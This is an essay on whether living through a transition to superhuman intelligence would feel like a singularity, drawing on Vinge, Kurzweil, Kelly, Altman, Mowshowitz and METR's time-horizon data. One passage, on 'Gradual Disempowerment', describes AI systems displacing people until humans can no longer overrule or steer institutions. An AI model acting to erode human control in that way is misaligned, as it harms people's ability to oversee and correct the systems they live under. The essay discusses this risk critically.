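# Would a transition to superhuman intelligence feel like a singularity to the people living through it?

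## What a singularity is, and what it would mean to feel one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes the world so fast or so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to what comes next. Most accounts centre on superhuman intelligence, an artificial or enhanced human intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers on the subject have mostly argued over whether and when a singularity will come and whether humanity would survive it, which are separate questions from what it would be like to live through one.

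Suppose the transition takes ten years, from 2030 to 2040. A bank clerk from 1900 could hardly follow a page of a 2040 newspaper, because he would lack even the words for most of what had changed. A historian in 2200 would see the decade as a kink in every chart, perhaps the sharpest one. A nurse who lives through it experiences it one day at a time, and on most days her shift starts at seven, her son has a cough and the hospital has changed its software again. She may feel that little is happening until she looks back in 2040, or she may spend those years unable to guess in autumn what her job will be by spring.

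The clerk and the historian are outsiders because they view the change from before or after it. A group that stays behind while others change would also be outside. The nurse is an insider, and nobody could tell from the historian's charts alone which of the two accounts she would give. The Australian writer Damien Broderick (2012) had in mind the same gap between living through a change and viewing it from outside. After going through the bad news of his day, he called it a "dull headache reality" and added that it might still be a blip on a curve of change that nobody can yet imagine.

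### How the word got its meaning

The use of "singularity" for a break in human history comes from Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early electronic computers. In a tribute published in 1958, a year after von Neumann died, Ulam recalled that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. Close to an essential singularity, the function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity. One remembered sentence is too little to tell whether von Neumann meant the technical sense, but Ulam's word "appearance" does imply that someone is observing the change.

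I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. In describing the explosion, he didn't discuss what people would notice.

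In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) joined the two ideas. He reasoned that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run through "what if" cases in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, open a gap between the new era and the human past as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. Vinge named four routes to such minds: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

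Vinge's 1993 talk already described the change as it would look from the inside. "From the human point of view", he wrote, it would throw away all the previous rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye. *Technological Singularity* (1993), another version of the essay, omits those opening words and describes the change as a throwing-away of the human rules. The omission turns a statement about how things would look to someone into a statement about how they would be. Vinge also admitted that he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

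His fiction had kept its heroes at a distance from the singularity. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) retells his stories from the 1980s in which characters sealed off from time emerge to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. From the evidence left behind, they work out that innovations had come years apart, then months, then days, until the record stops. They have to reconstruct events as historians would, with no witness left to tell them how the last months felt.

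Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularised the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He described a period, rather than a point, of change so rapid and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly, and he dated it to the 2040s. He based this on what he had earlier called the law of accelerating returns. Sandberg (2009) summarises the law in *An overview of models of technological singularity*: each stage of an evolutionary process provides better methods for building the next, and success draws in more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, people have used the word "singularity" inconsistently, and AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

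### Claims that can come apart

That inconsistency matters because some of the things people call a singularity could happen without anybody feeling them. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people in 1998 to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument on a mailing list followed.

One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that the word covered three different claims. The first, verticality, is that technological development becomes extremely fast. The second, superintelligence, is that minds greater than human ones come into existence. The third, unpredictability, is that people before the event cannot know what comes after it. Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe all three. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that there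 was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature.

Each claim can be true while another is false. Bostrom describes a world with technology that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, but where nobody is any smarter. Progress would be very fast by present standards, though the difficulty of designing complicated things would slow it. Vinge agreed in his replies that this would not lead to a singularity. He expected progress to level off once the tools and the design problems grew too complex to handle. He also called verticality only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

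Sandberg's "linear takeover" model describes superintelligence without verticality. Human intelligence stays constant at some level X, while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, a + bt, where t is time. But people are poor at telling apart degrees of intelligence far below their own and good at telling apart degrees near it. If the whole human range lies between 95 and 100 on some scale and machines gain one point a year from zero, they will look more or less stupid for most of a century and then pass everybody within five years. Sandberg expresses the impression they make as e^(a+bt), which multiplies by the same factor every year while the real ability only adds the same amount. This exponential is an assumption about perception, and he offers no measurements to support it. Still, the case is important because people would be convinced they had seen a jump even though a record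 of machine ability would show a straight line.

Damien Sullivan, a participant in the mailing-list argument, imagined a different mismatch, in which human beings dissolve into a soup of linked thinking abilities while an economist observes only a modest increase in national product (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). In that scenario, someone looking for the singularity in growth statistics would miss it.

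Bostrom thought the claim of unpredictability could be false even if the other two claims were true. For example, he was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he thought its makers' values might determine much else about the future. But he granted that people could know many facts about such a future and still have no intuitive grasp of what living in it would be like.

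Broderick, another of the thirteen, reported a different classification, which he got from Sandberg. In the Transcension, people become something more than human and unknowable. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is a date after which nobody can predict or understand much of what happens. The Inflexion Point is where an S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to flatten. On the simplest such curve, this happens when half of everything knowable is known, and people alive at the time would see the fastest change in history begin to slow. Vinge replied that the Wall was part of what he had meant, and that he had never claimed anything would become infinite. Some growth equations do give an infinite value on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity, but Vinge's idea does not depend on them. By 2009, Sandberg had listed nine meanings of the word "singularity".

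Verticality and superintelligence, if they came, would be objective singularities, meaning breaks in the course of events that someone could identify from a record, whatever anyone had felt. Unpredictability is harder to classify because it depends on who is trying to predict. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, held in Elon University's collection of predictions, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. His claim concerns what someone outside the transition, in 1995, could know about the world after it. The nurse's plans depend instead on whether a person in 2035 could see as far as 2036.

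### Four parts of the experience

A subjective singularity is the experience of such a break by someone living through it. None of these writers divides that experience into components. The working division into four below was made for this question and is not established in the literature. It is useful because each component comes with observations that would count for or against it.

Loss of foresight means people can no longer predict even the near future that matters to their own plans. To test for it, one could ask people to write down what they expect of their job, income and household over the next year or two, then check their forecasts at the end of that time. Forecasts clearly worse than those of people a generation earlier would be evidence of it, as would a widespread retreat from long training courses and long loans. Forecasts as good as before would be evidence against it. Failure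 to predict the far future would not be evidence of it, because people have always failed at that. Vinge thought science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the coming change, as "an opaque wall across the future", but they could presumably still plan the next few months of their own lives.

Loss of understanding is the inability to grasp what is already happening, even when someone explains it. The last condition matters most, because much of what people don't understand can still be explained. Hardly anyone can say how a refrigerator works, but a good teacher can explain it in an hour. Sullivan remarked in 1998 that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, but a team of engineers does. Evidence for this component would be events that matter to people and that both specialists and the public still cannot understand after patient explanation. If explanations still work, the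 component is absent, even if few people ask for them.

Overload is distress, disorientation or failure to function because change outpaces the capacity to adapt. The American journalist Alvin Toffler gave it its popular name, future shock, in a 1965 magazine essay and then a best-selling 1970 book. He modelled it on culture shock, the confusion travellers feel in a country where none of the familiar cues work. Unlike a traveller, a person whose own society has changed can't go home to familiar surroundings. Toffler attributed future shock to "too much change in too short a time" and considered it a real sickness that large numbers of people already had.

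Toffler proposed that rapid change strains both the body and the mind. Anything new triggers an alerting response, in which attention sharpens and the heart and muscles prepare for action. Prolonged change brings on a slower hormonal stress reaction that wears the body down. The mind can take in only so much information and make only so many decisions in a given time, and novelty uses up that capacity quickly because unfamiliar situations require decisions that habit would otherwise handle. People pushed beyond the range they can adapt to become confused, anxious or apathetic. Toffler held that the rate of change has this effect by itself, whether the changes are good or bad. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim. Evidence that strain rises with the total amount of change, including welcome change, would support it. If strain followed only losses, such as losing a job or a friend,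 the cause would be the losses rather than the speed of change.

The sense of rupture, the fourth component, is the conviction that life has divided into a before and an after. It is good evidence of rupture if people bring up such a division unprompted and roughly agree on its date, and evidence against it if they describe their lives as one continuous story or cannot say when things changed. Much may depend on how long the transition takes. Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which would take perhaps less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors, from a soft takeoff, which would last years and leave people who might still dispute when it began and ended. It is hard to imagine living through a hard takeoff without a sense of rupture, but in a soft takeoff that sense would quite possibly never form.

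The components can occur separately. A currency trader lives with very little foresight and may enjoy it, and an emigrant can feel a sharp rupture while understanding her new country perfectly well. If someone says that her life has split in two, then in the relevant sense it has, but she can be mistaken about her own foresight or understanding. She could feel in full command of events and describe a calm decade, even though a check of her forecasts would show that she had been wrong about nearly everything that happened.

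### Which insider

The nurse also stands for three kinds of insider. The first has no new aids and meets the transition with the mind and equipment she had before. The second can ask a superhuman system what is going on and let it handle some of the load. The third has had her own mind augmented, meaning that tools, training, biology or a direct link to machines have raised her mental capacity. The border between the second and the third is blurred, because tools can also augment a mind. A fair test is whether she can herself follow more than she could before, or only receives answers that she has to take on trust.

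Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involve augmenting people, so the augmented person is a third insider to consider. In 2005 he hoped that amplified intelligence might let researchers keep up with events as they neared a runaway. In the 1998 argument he had gone further, conceding that augmented participants "might take it in stride". For unaltered people he could hope at best for kind treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Brand feared a similar split in society, in which the world makes sense only to those near the leading edge of technology.

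The transition may therefore feel like a singularity to some insiders and not to others, even if they live close together. Vinge suggested in his 1998 replies that the world's backward regions might end up spread throughout the advanced ones, "perhaps even city block by city block".

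## The argument over whether a singularity disappears for those inside it

Vinge's critics objected in 1998 that perhaps only bystanders ever see a singularity, and the objection has come back in every decade since. Someone who grows along with the technology would find the present familiar and the far future hazy, much as people do now, and would never experience a day when everything changed. A singularity could then happen objectively without feeling like one to the people who keep up.

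Both sides have argued mostly from analogies with embryos, neurons, black holes and chess. These arguments can test whether beliefs about the transition are consistent and clarify which insiders a claim covers, but they can't establish how anyone will feel.

### Horizons that move

Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen who commented on Vinge's idea, pointed out that every prediction is made by somebody, who picks the quantities to follow and estimates them some way ahead. The same event can therefore be unforeseeable for one person and routine for another. He preferred the name "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon belongs to an observer, people can approach it from many directions, and it moves as they approach. He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because nobody had an adequate model of modern civilisation as a whole and most people had never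 tried to build one. He expected a future with more and cleverer people and machines to confuse them about as much as the present did.

Chislenko had not shown that people in 1998 had lost foresight or understanding. A farmer in 1700 had no model of his civilisation either, and he could still plan next year's planting. Chislenko's argument does make it doubtful that general confusion about where the world is going is a sign of a singularity, since people can live normally with that confusion all their lives.

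He also distrusted the sense that an explosion is always about to happen. People had watched population, energy use, space travel and computing power in turn, with the same excitement each time. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed that people watch whatever is about to peak, but thought computing was a special case because of its plausible link to superhuman intelligence.

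Damien Sullivan, also one of the thirteen, argued that a transition bewilders those who don't change with it. A chimpanzee watching early humans take over its range would be lost, as would isolated hunter-gatherers who met an industrial society. But Vinge's idea seemed to imply that even the people causing the change, and those eagerly following their work, would be unable to understand it as it happened. Sullivan found this unsupported. He thought the rest of humanity could keep up too, though possibly only with far better schooling.

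In one of the mailing-list posts by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan went further and suggested that the singularity had already happened or was under way. He argued that language, money, writing and law had let people form companies, whose chief executives base their decisions on more thinking than any one mind could do. If he is right, everyone alive is inside the singularity and has not noticed. But his argument depends on counting organisations as superhuman minds, and a company that can build airliners is still far from exceeding the best human thinkers in nearly every field.

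Michael Lorrey (1998) gave the objection its most definite form in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, a post to the same list. He argued that as people approach the singularity, their intelligence grows, and so does their ability to imagine what lies beyond it. Each observer still thinks of himself as simply human but can see a little further ahead than before, so the singularity always remains in the future.

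The argument works only if the two effects cancel. As a rough model, h = a/p, where p is the pace of change, a is a person's ability to follow it, and h is the number of years ahead she can usefully predict. Lorrey assumed that a rises as fast as p. If instead the pace doubles every two years and her ability every four, h halves every four years. After twelve years, a woman who could once predict eight years ahead can predict only one, even though she has become eight times as able. Whether human ability rises at close to the required rate would have to be measured.

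Lorrey made an exception for people more than a certain number of software generations behind. He said they would find themselves obsolete in their careers and their culture, though there would always be niches and reservations for them. Another member of the list, den Otter (1998), was less sure about the niches. He also objected that if the singularity begins when superintelligence appears, it is a real event on a fixed date, whether or not anybody's horizon has moved. He is surely right about the date, but Lorrey's claim about what people would experience could still be true.

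### Who would be there to feel it

In his reply on 19 September, Vinge agreed that a person who becomes greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, which concedes much of the critics' argument. He kept the word "singularity" for two reasons.

One reason was the size of the change. "Horizon" reminded him of past technological horizons, which the human mind's innate flexibility could accommodate. He thought the coming change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. But he weakened this reason by conceding that augmented participants might adapt easily even to that. If so, size alone would not produce a subjective singularity for them.

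His other reason was that the horizon metaphor assumes the traveller stays the same person. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. He thought that change too large to describe as the embryo moving towards its horizon, even though the child in a sense contains the embryo and could be called an enhanced version of it. He also pointed to distributed computer systems, in which processes constantly form and dissolve. If some of those processes were at least as powerful as a human mind, he expected "weird things" to happen to the idea of a self, and he found it hard to see the outcome as "us" moving on to better things. He granted the metaphor only one advantage, that it implies change is ongoing.

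In an essay attached to his earlier replies, Vinge had imagined billions of linked minds, many of them superhuman, that merge to work on a very hard problem and later break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size, for tasks that need mobility. Such a world would undermine the lasting self that most people take as the basis of their existence.

If Vinge is right and nobody persists through the transition, it is hard to say whose experience is in question. An embryo has no experience to lose, and the child it becomes doesn't remember being one. To feel a rupture, a person must live through the change and remember life before it. If the change ends one person and begins another, nobody who emerges from it can feel that her life has split in two. The embryo analogy therefore supports Vinge's opponents on the narrow question of feeling. But it also undermines their reassurance that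 we would take the change in stride, since we would not be there afterward.

Some people would still have the experience, though. The person who is about to change can dread it, and so can the people around her. If the nurse's sister had her mind augmented and came home with all her memories but no interest in anything the two of them used to share, the nurse would have good reason to divide her life into a before and an after, even if her sister had none.

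Augmentation could differ from the growth of an embryo by coming in small steps and leaving memory intact, so that the person at each stage would remember the one before. A woman of forty has almost nothing in common with herself at four, yet she usually regards the two as one life. Chislenko recommended this attitude in advance. He called improvement beyond recognition "death forward", considered it a subjective problem with a subjective solution, and advised people to think of themselves as processes. That would probably be easier if the changes took decades rather than a week.

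Vinge himself gave a reason why even a large change might feel small. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's. Most of what a brain does already happens outside awareness, and a mind that did vastly more there might seem to its owner like an ordinary mind with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". Such a person would act on conclusions she could not have reached before, and she might not be able to trace how she reached them. It is debatable whether she would understand those conclusions, but the experience doesn't sound overwhelming.

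### Kelly against Kurzweil

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, extended the claim in 2006 from augmented people to everybody. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in his online book The Technium, he argued that a transition of this kind, to a new level of organisation, is imperceptible from within and becomes visible only from the new level. He wrote that a mind is a singularity compared with a neuron, but that the path from a few neurons to many to an alert mind would seem, from a neuron's viewpoint, like a slow gathering of more neurons. He thought language came to our ancestors in the same way, with no moment of disruption. He expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary, with acceleration hiding the real change, a change in the rules of the game.

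Kelly's examples don't support so strong a claim. A neuron has no viewpoint, so its failure to notice a mind isn't evidence about beings who do notice things. The first speakers left no record of what they felt, and if language took many generations to develop, no single speaker could have compared life before it with life after. Kelly also retells a friend's joke about a man at a campfire 100,000 years ago who announces that everybody is talking, in words, and whose companions ask whether he has been drinking. The man in the joke notices the transition while living through it, although the others don't believe him.

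The investor Esther Dyson told Kelly that people go through something close to a singularity every morning when they wake up, because a dreamer doesn't know that waking is possible and understands it only by looking back. This is a better analogy than the neuron, and it shows that Kelly's argument leaves out how long recognition takes. The sleeper recognises the change within seconds. If people can see a transition only in retrospect, a delay of three centuries would mean that nobody ever feels a rupture, but with a delay of three years the nurse would feel it in the middle of her career.

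Kurzweil (2006) replied to Kelly in May of that year. He accepted that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he said the metaphor had always referred to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see from outside, and not to infinity. He also argued that smooth growth can still transform the world once it reaches a certain level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 connected machines to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network doubled in the same way, from 10 million to 20, 40 and 80 million, with far greater consequences.

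The example works well because the threshold comes from the fixed number of people a society has to connect, not from the curve itself. It answers Kelly's complaint about charts but not his main claim, since a network could transform the world while its users felt that each year was much like the last.

Kurzweil had already written in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, that growth before the middle of the century would be mathematically finite but so extreme that it would appear to rupture the fabric of history. "That, at least, will be the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity", he added. People who had merged with their technology would presumably see it differently. So by 2006 Kurzweil agreed with Lorrey about enhanced people and with Vinge about everyone else, while only Kelly held that even unaltered people would find the transition ordinary.

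A parable in the same chapter fits this less well than Kurzweil may have intended. The owner of a lake sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of it and goes on holiday. The pads double every few days, and when he returns a few weeks later they cover the whole lake and his fish are dead. He is shocked because he was away. If he had stayed, he would have watched the cover grow from roughly 3 percent to 6, 12, 25 and 50. But he would not have called that ordinary, and by the time it was obvious he would have had only a few days to save the fish.

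### What the event-horizon analogy supports

An event horizon is the surface around a black hole from within which nothing, light included, can get out. General relativity puts no wall or flash of light there. What a falling person can feel is the tide, the difference between the pull on her feet and the pull on her head. For a body of length L, falling feet first, that difference at the horizon is about

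c⁶L / (4G²M²),

where M is the mass of the black hole, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. Because M is squared and sits in the denominator, larger black holes are gentler. At the horizon of one with ten times the mass of the Sun, a two-metre person would feel a stretch some twenty million times as strong as the Earth's gravity, and it would have killed her well before she got there. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has about four million times the Sun's mass, and at its horizon the stretch is about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity. She would notice nothing. Someone watching from far away would meanwhile see her slow down, redden and fade without ever seeing her cross.

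The analogy holds in that an insider and an outsider can describe the same event very differently without either being wrong. It also suggests that whether the crossing is easy depends on the particular case. Tidal force comes from a difference in pull between two parts of the same body, and its nearest social counterpart is probably uneven change. Hal Finney, writing on the 1998 list, feared a "social shear" in which some people push ahead as fast as they can, some hang back, and others try to hold society together. Hanson replied that growth had been like this for a long time, since there had always been more ideas than people could put to use. His reply covers the shear people have lived with so far, but it doesn't rule out a much larger one that they could not live with.

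In other respects the analogy fails. Chislenko and Lorrey had in mind a sailor's horizon, which retreats as the ship advances. Lorrey's conclusion that nobody will ever reach the singularity follows from that picture, but it contradicts the event-horizon analogy, in which the horizon doesn't retreat and the traveller crosses it. The laws of physics are also the same on both sides of an event horizon, whereas Vinge's main point was that the old rules would stop working. And the falling person stays who she is, so the analogy doesn't address whether anyone persists.

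It also doesn't get rid of the infinity. In general relativity, a simple black hole still has a singularity inside it, where the curvature of space and time grows without limit. Someone who fell into the black hole at the center of our galaxy would feel nothing as she crossed the horizon, but she could no longer get out. She would reach the singularity in about a minute at most, and tidal forces would tear her apart on the way.

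### Altman's gentle singularity

In 1998 Vinge used the word "gentle" for one possible takeoff, in which humanity and its machines slowly form a single larger organism. He thought this much less likely than a very hard takeoff. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a gentle takeoff his main forecast in the essay *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", he wrote, adding that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He expected that living through the rest would feel "impressive but manageable".

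His case has three premises, any one of which could be true without the others. The first is that progress follows one smooth curve, which always looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back. He asked readers to compare how a prediction of close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years had actually gone.

Even if the curve is smooth, a gradual change in one quantity can cause an abrupt change in another. The cost of software that does a clerk's work may fall by the same percentage every year, but she loses her job in the year it drops below her salary. Altman himself expected "whole classes of jobs going away". A smooth curve does make it less likely that society as a whole will share one sudden break, but any one person may still experience one.

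Mark Pesce, a technology writer whom Vinge once accused in person of being a gradualist, still thinks the change is gradual. He notes in *Peri-Singular* (2026) that extinctions that look instantaneous in rock took tens of thousands to millions of years. But he no longer expects people living through a gradual change to be calm. He describes the present as a gradient that runs up to "utterly overwhelmed" and says he is further along it every day. This is weak evidence about people in general, because he is one writer describing his own time, but it does show that someone can believe the change is gradual and still feel overloaded.

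Altman's second premise is that wonders become routine. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. Altman thought most of us had got used to AI after some initial shock. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his passage-by-passage reply *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, did not think this was true of people in general, or even of Altman's readers. Mowshowitz follows AI for a living, and even he had not found time to work out what the latest models could do. He argued that people tell themselves they are used to AI so that they can get on with their day, and that they manage this mostly by ignoring it.

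Getting used to a change and ignoring it affect the components of the experience differently. Someone who is used to a thing knows what it does and is no longer impressed, while someone who is ignoring it may have lost track of what is happening around her without realising. Both would say in a survey that they were fine. Mowshowitz offers no more data than Altman does, but his description seems at least as plausible for a busy person with a new tool every month.

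The third premise is that "people are capable of adapting to almost anything". Altman's evidence is historical, particularly the new jobs people found after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz replied that there are some things nobody adapts to, such as decapitation. Nor can people adapt enough to compete with something sufficiently more capable. Earlier tools left people as the most capable agents, so when one kind of work disappeared, they could do another. A superintelligence would also do the new work. In chess, a human and a machine working together could for a while beat a machine alone, but eventually the human stopped adding anything. Mowshowitz expected the same to happen to the people who, in Altman's proposal, would "plug in" and merge with the technology.

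On this premise, Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. Past adaptation shows what people can do when a change still leaves them something to be good at, which superhuman intelligence, unlike the steam engine, would not. Altman's reassurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes doesn't help much because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, people in 1000 BCE plausibly did the same.

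All three premises also have a timing problem. Altman wrote that humanity was *close* to building digital superintelligence, so the calm he observed in 2025 came before it existed. Mowshowitz remarked that building something makes the world look weird, but being close to building it does not. He also found it hard not to read the essay as an interested party asking not to be regulated. Altman's motives are a reason to want better evidence for his forecast than his own impression, though they don't make the forecast false.

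In the essay, Altman denied only some of the components. He expected no overload, and he expected no rupture because the change would come "bit by bit". But he conceded a loss of long-range foresight, writing that it was hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. He did not discuss whether people would understand what was happening.

### Whether anyone could miss it

Vinge came to hold the opposite view, or at least to state it more bluntly. In a video interview reported in The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be 'very obvious'* (2011), he said the event would be spectacular enough to leave no question. One sign would be real-world events that no human can explain, and the other would be people who say the singularity has happened and can outperform you at everything. Annalee Newitz, who interviewed him, later recalled in Gizmodo's *This Is What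 It Feels Like to Pass Through A Singularity* that his examples included mountains where there had been ocean and people who solved differential equations in their heads.

This is consistent with what Vinge granted in 1998, because both signs are ones an unaltered person would see. The second also requires an augmented person next to her, who may have had no trouble with the event. Vinge's confidence also fits a fast transition better than a slow one. His 1998 list of possibilities included, under the heading of no singularity, one that occurs but is "not recognizable".

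Newitz doubted that even the mountains would be obvious, because people may not be startled by something they have long imagined. Writing in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance, Newitz thought the most shocking thing was how few people were shocked, since many had vaguely assumed it already. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace, but that the event might still be a great surprise. The two views are hard to test against each other beforehand. The surveillance case suggests that expecting something removes the surprise of learning about it, but people might still be surprised if their own streets and jobs changed.

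Vinge also joked in the interview that if nothing had happened by 2070, there would still be believers insisting that the singularity had happened and nobody had noticed. The joke points to a difficulty for Kelly. If a transition feels ordinary from within, people can't tell whether they are in a singularity from how ordinary their lives feel, because they should expect ordinary life without one too.

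### Calm as evidence

Inferring safety from calm runs into the same difficulty. An observation favours one possibility over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose people have a 95 percent chance of feeling calm in a transition that is going well and a 90 percent chance in one where they are slowly losing control. Someone who starts at even odds and observes calm should raise the chance that things are going well to only about 51 percent. The stronger Altman and Kelly's case that insiders will feel calm whatever happens, the less anyone can learn from that calm. Calm is still good evidence against a sudden catastrophe already in progress, since few people would be calm during one.

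Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe such a slow loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes and spending. As AI systems take over more of the labour and thinking, institutions depend on people less, and that influence shrinks. Each replacement can make sense to whoever decides on it, because the system is cheaper or better and a competitor is already using one. The losses also reinforce each other, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. People could permanently lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under without any machine seizing power, so there would be no particular day on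 which they lost it.

This argument is about incentives, and nobody has observed the outcome it describes. Its critics can reply that people keep their formal powers, that AI systems that faithfully serve their owners would leave at least those owners in charge, and that a slow change gives everybody time to object. The last reply is closest to the view of Altman, who trusts society to "learn and adapt quickly". But time helps only if people are watching for the right problem. Mowshowitz also asked how diffusing power among many users, as Altman proposes, would prevent gradual disempowerment at all.

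The nurse would learn more by finding out whether anyone at the hospital could still overrule the system that decides which patients to admit, and whether the hospital could keep running if they did. Her own state of mind would be a poor indicator, because her shifts might have become easier and she might sincerely report that the past ten years had been manageable.

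## What the mathematics of growth says about fast change on a human clock

The nurse can't judge the pace of change by how calm she feels, but she could use a growth curve to work out how much will change over a fixed period, such as the time it takes to train for a new job. This arithmetic is mostly relevant to foresight and overload. She can't use it to tell what anyone would feel, because a quantity can grow enormously without affecting her life.

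### The missing knee

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. If the doubling time is d, the value s years before any chosen date E is

x(E − s) = x(E) · 2^(−s/d).

Dividing by x(E) leaves 2^(−s/d), which doesn't depend on E. So a chart that ends at E, with the last value at the top of the page, shows the same curve whether E is 1900 or 2100. The curve stays near the bottom for most of the chart, then rises steeply at the right-hand edge. The bend, or knee, is there only because the chart stops there. Philip Winston showed this in drawings that Kelly added to his essay in The Technium. Each time Winston extended the curve by ten years, the part that had looked vertical became flat, and the curve looked vertical at the new edge instead.

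The computer scientist Ed Felten starts from the same property in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. A bank account that earns 1 percent a year also grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years, with no strange consequences. Felten finds only the rate of growth in computing remarkable. Under the rule of thumb called Moore's law, the speed and capacity of computers doubled every 18 months for roughly fifty years. Those 33 doublings amount to a ten-billion-fold increase.

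The rate matters because many parts of human life, such as a three-year course, a pregnancy, a mortgage or a career, have lengths that don't depend on what computers are doing. Over a stretch of length L, a quantity with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). During a three-year course, the bank account gains 3 percent and Moore's law gives a factor of four. A capability that doubles every 7 months grows about 35-fold, and one that doubles every 4 months grows 512-fold. There is still no special date, since next year's students face the same factor as this year's, but the faster exponentials change too much during a course for a student to ignore.

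In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) estimates that ten thousand years ago the human population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. At that rate, it grew 3 percent over an eighty-year life, and he infers that individuals hardly noticed any systematic change.

The reverse inference, from a large growth factor to a strong feeling of change, is much less reliable. Moore's law multiplies computing power about a hundred million times over a forty-year career, yet plenty of people worked through most of those doublings without having to change their plans. How much the growth matters to a student depends on whether it affects the skills her course is teaching her.

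### How fast AI task length is growing

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes closer to measuring that. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on more than a hundred tasks and then estimates, for each AI model, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert. The model usually finishes them several times faster.

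According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised estimates, the old estimate was that time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, came out in January 2026 and included more long tasks. It gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The forum post rounds the new pace to tenfold a year. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

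Suppose a student starts a three-year course when the best systems have a horizon of one hour. At the old rate, the horizon will be 35 hours when she graduates, roughly a working week. With a doubling time of 4 months, it will be 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. With a doubling time of 89 days, it will be some 5,000 hours, more than two working years. She could plan for any one of these if she knew which to expect. But experts revise the doubling time from one year to the next, and a difference of a few months is enough to turn a useful assistant into a possible replacement. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, which makes it harder for her to plan.

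METR warns that its measurements have several limits. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained and easy to score, while most jobs are messier. The human times come from skilled people who know little about the particular project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Models also perform unevenly on tasks near their horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR corrected an error in its measurements in March 2026. Since May it has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the figure of 512 hours is more than thirty times that limit.

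These numbers are good evidence that someone choosing a career in software can no longer predict as far ahead. They are much weaker evidence about the nurse, because nobody has timed her work in this way.

### Growth with an end date

A literal singularity would need growth faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks to zero. The simplest curve of that kind is the hyperbola

x = C/(T − t),

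where C is a constant and T is the date on which x becomes infinite. Differentiating gives dx/dt = x²/C. Exponential growth is proportional to x, while here it is proportional to x squared, so the growth rate itself rises as x rises.

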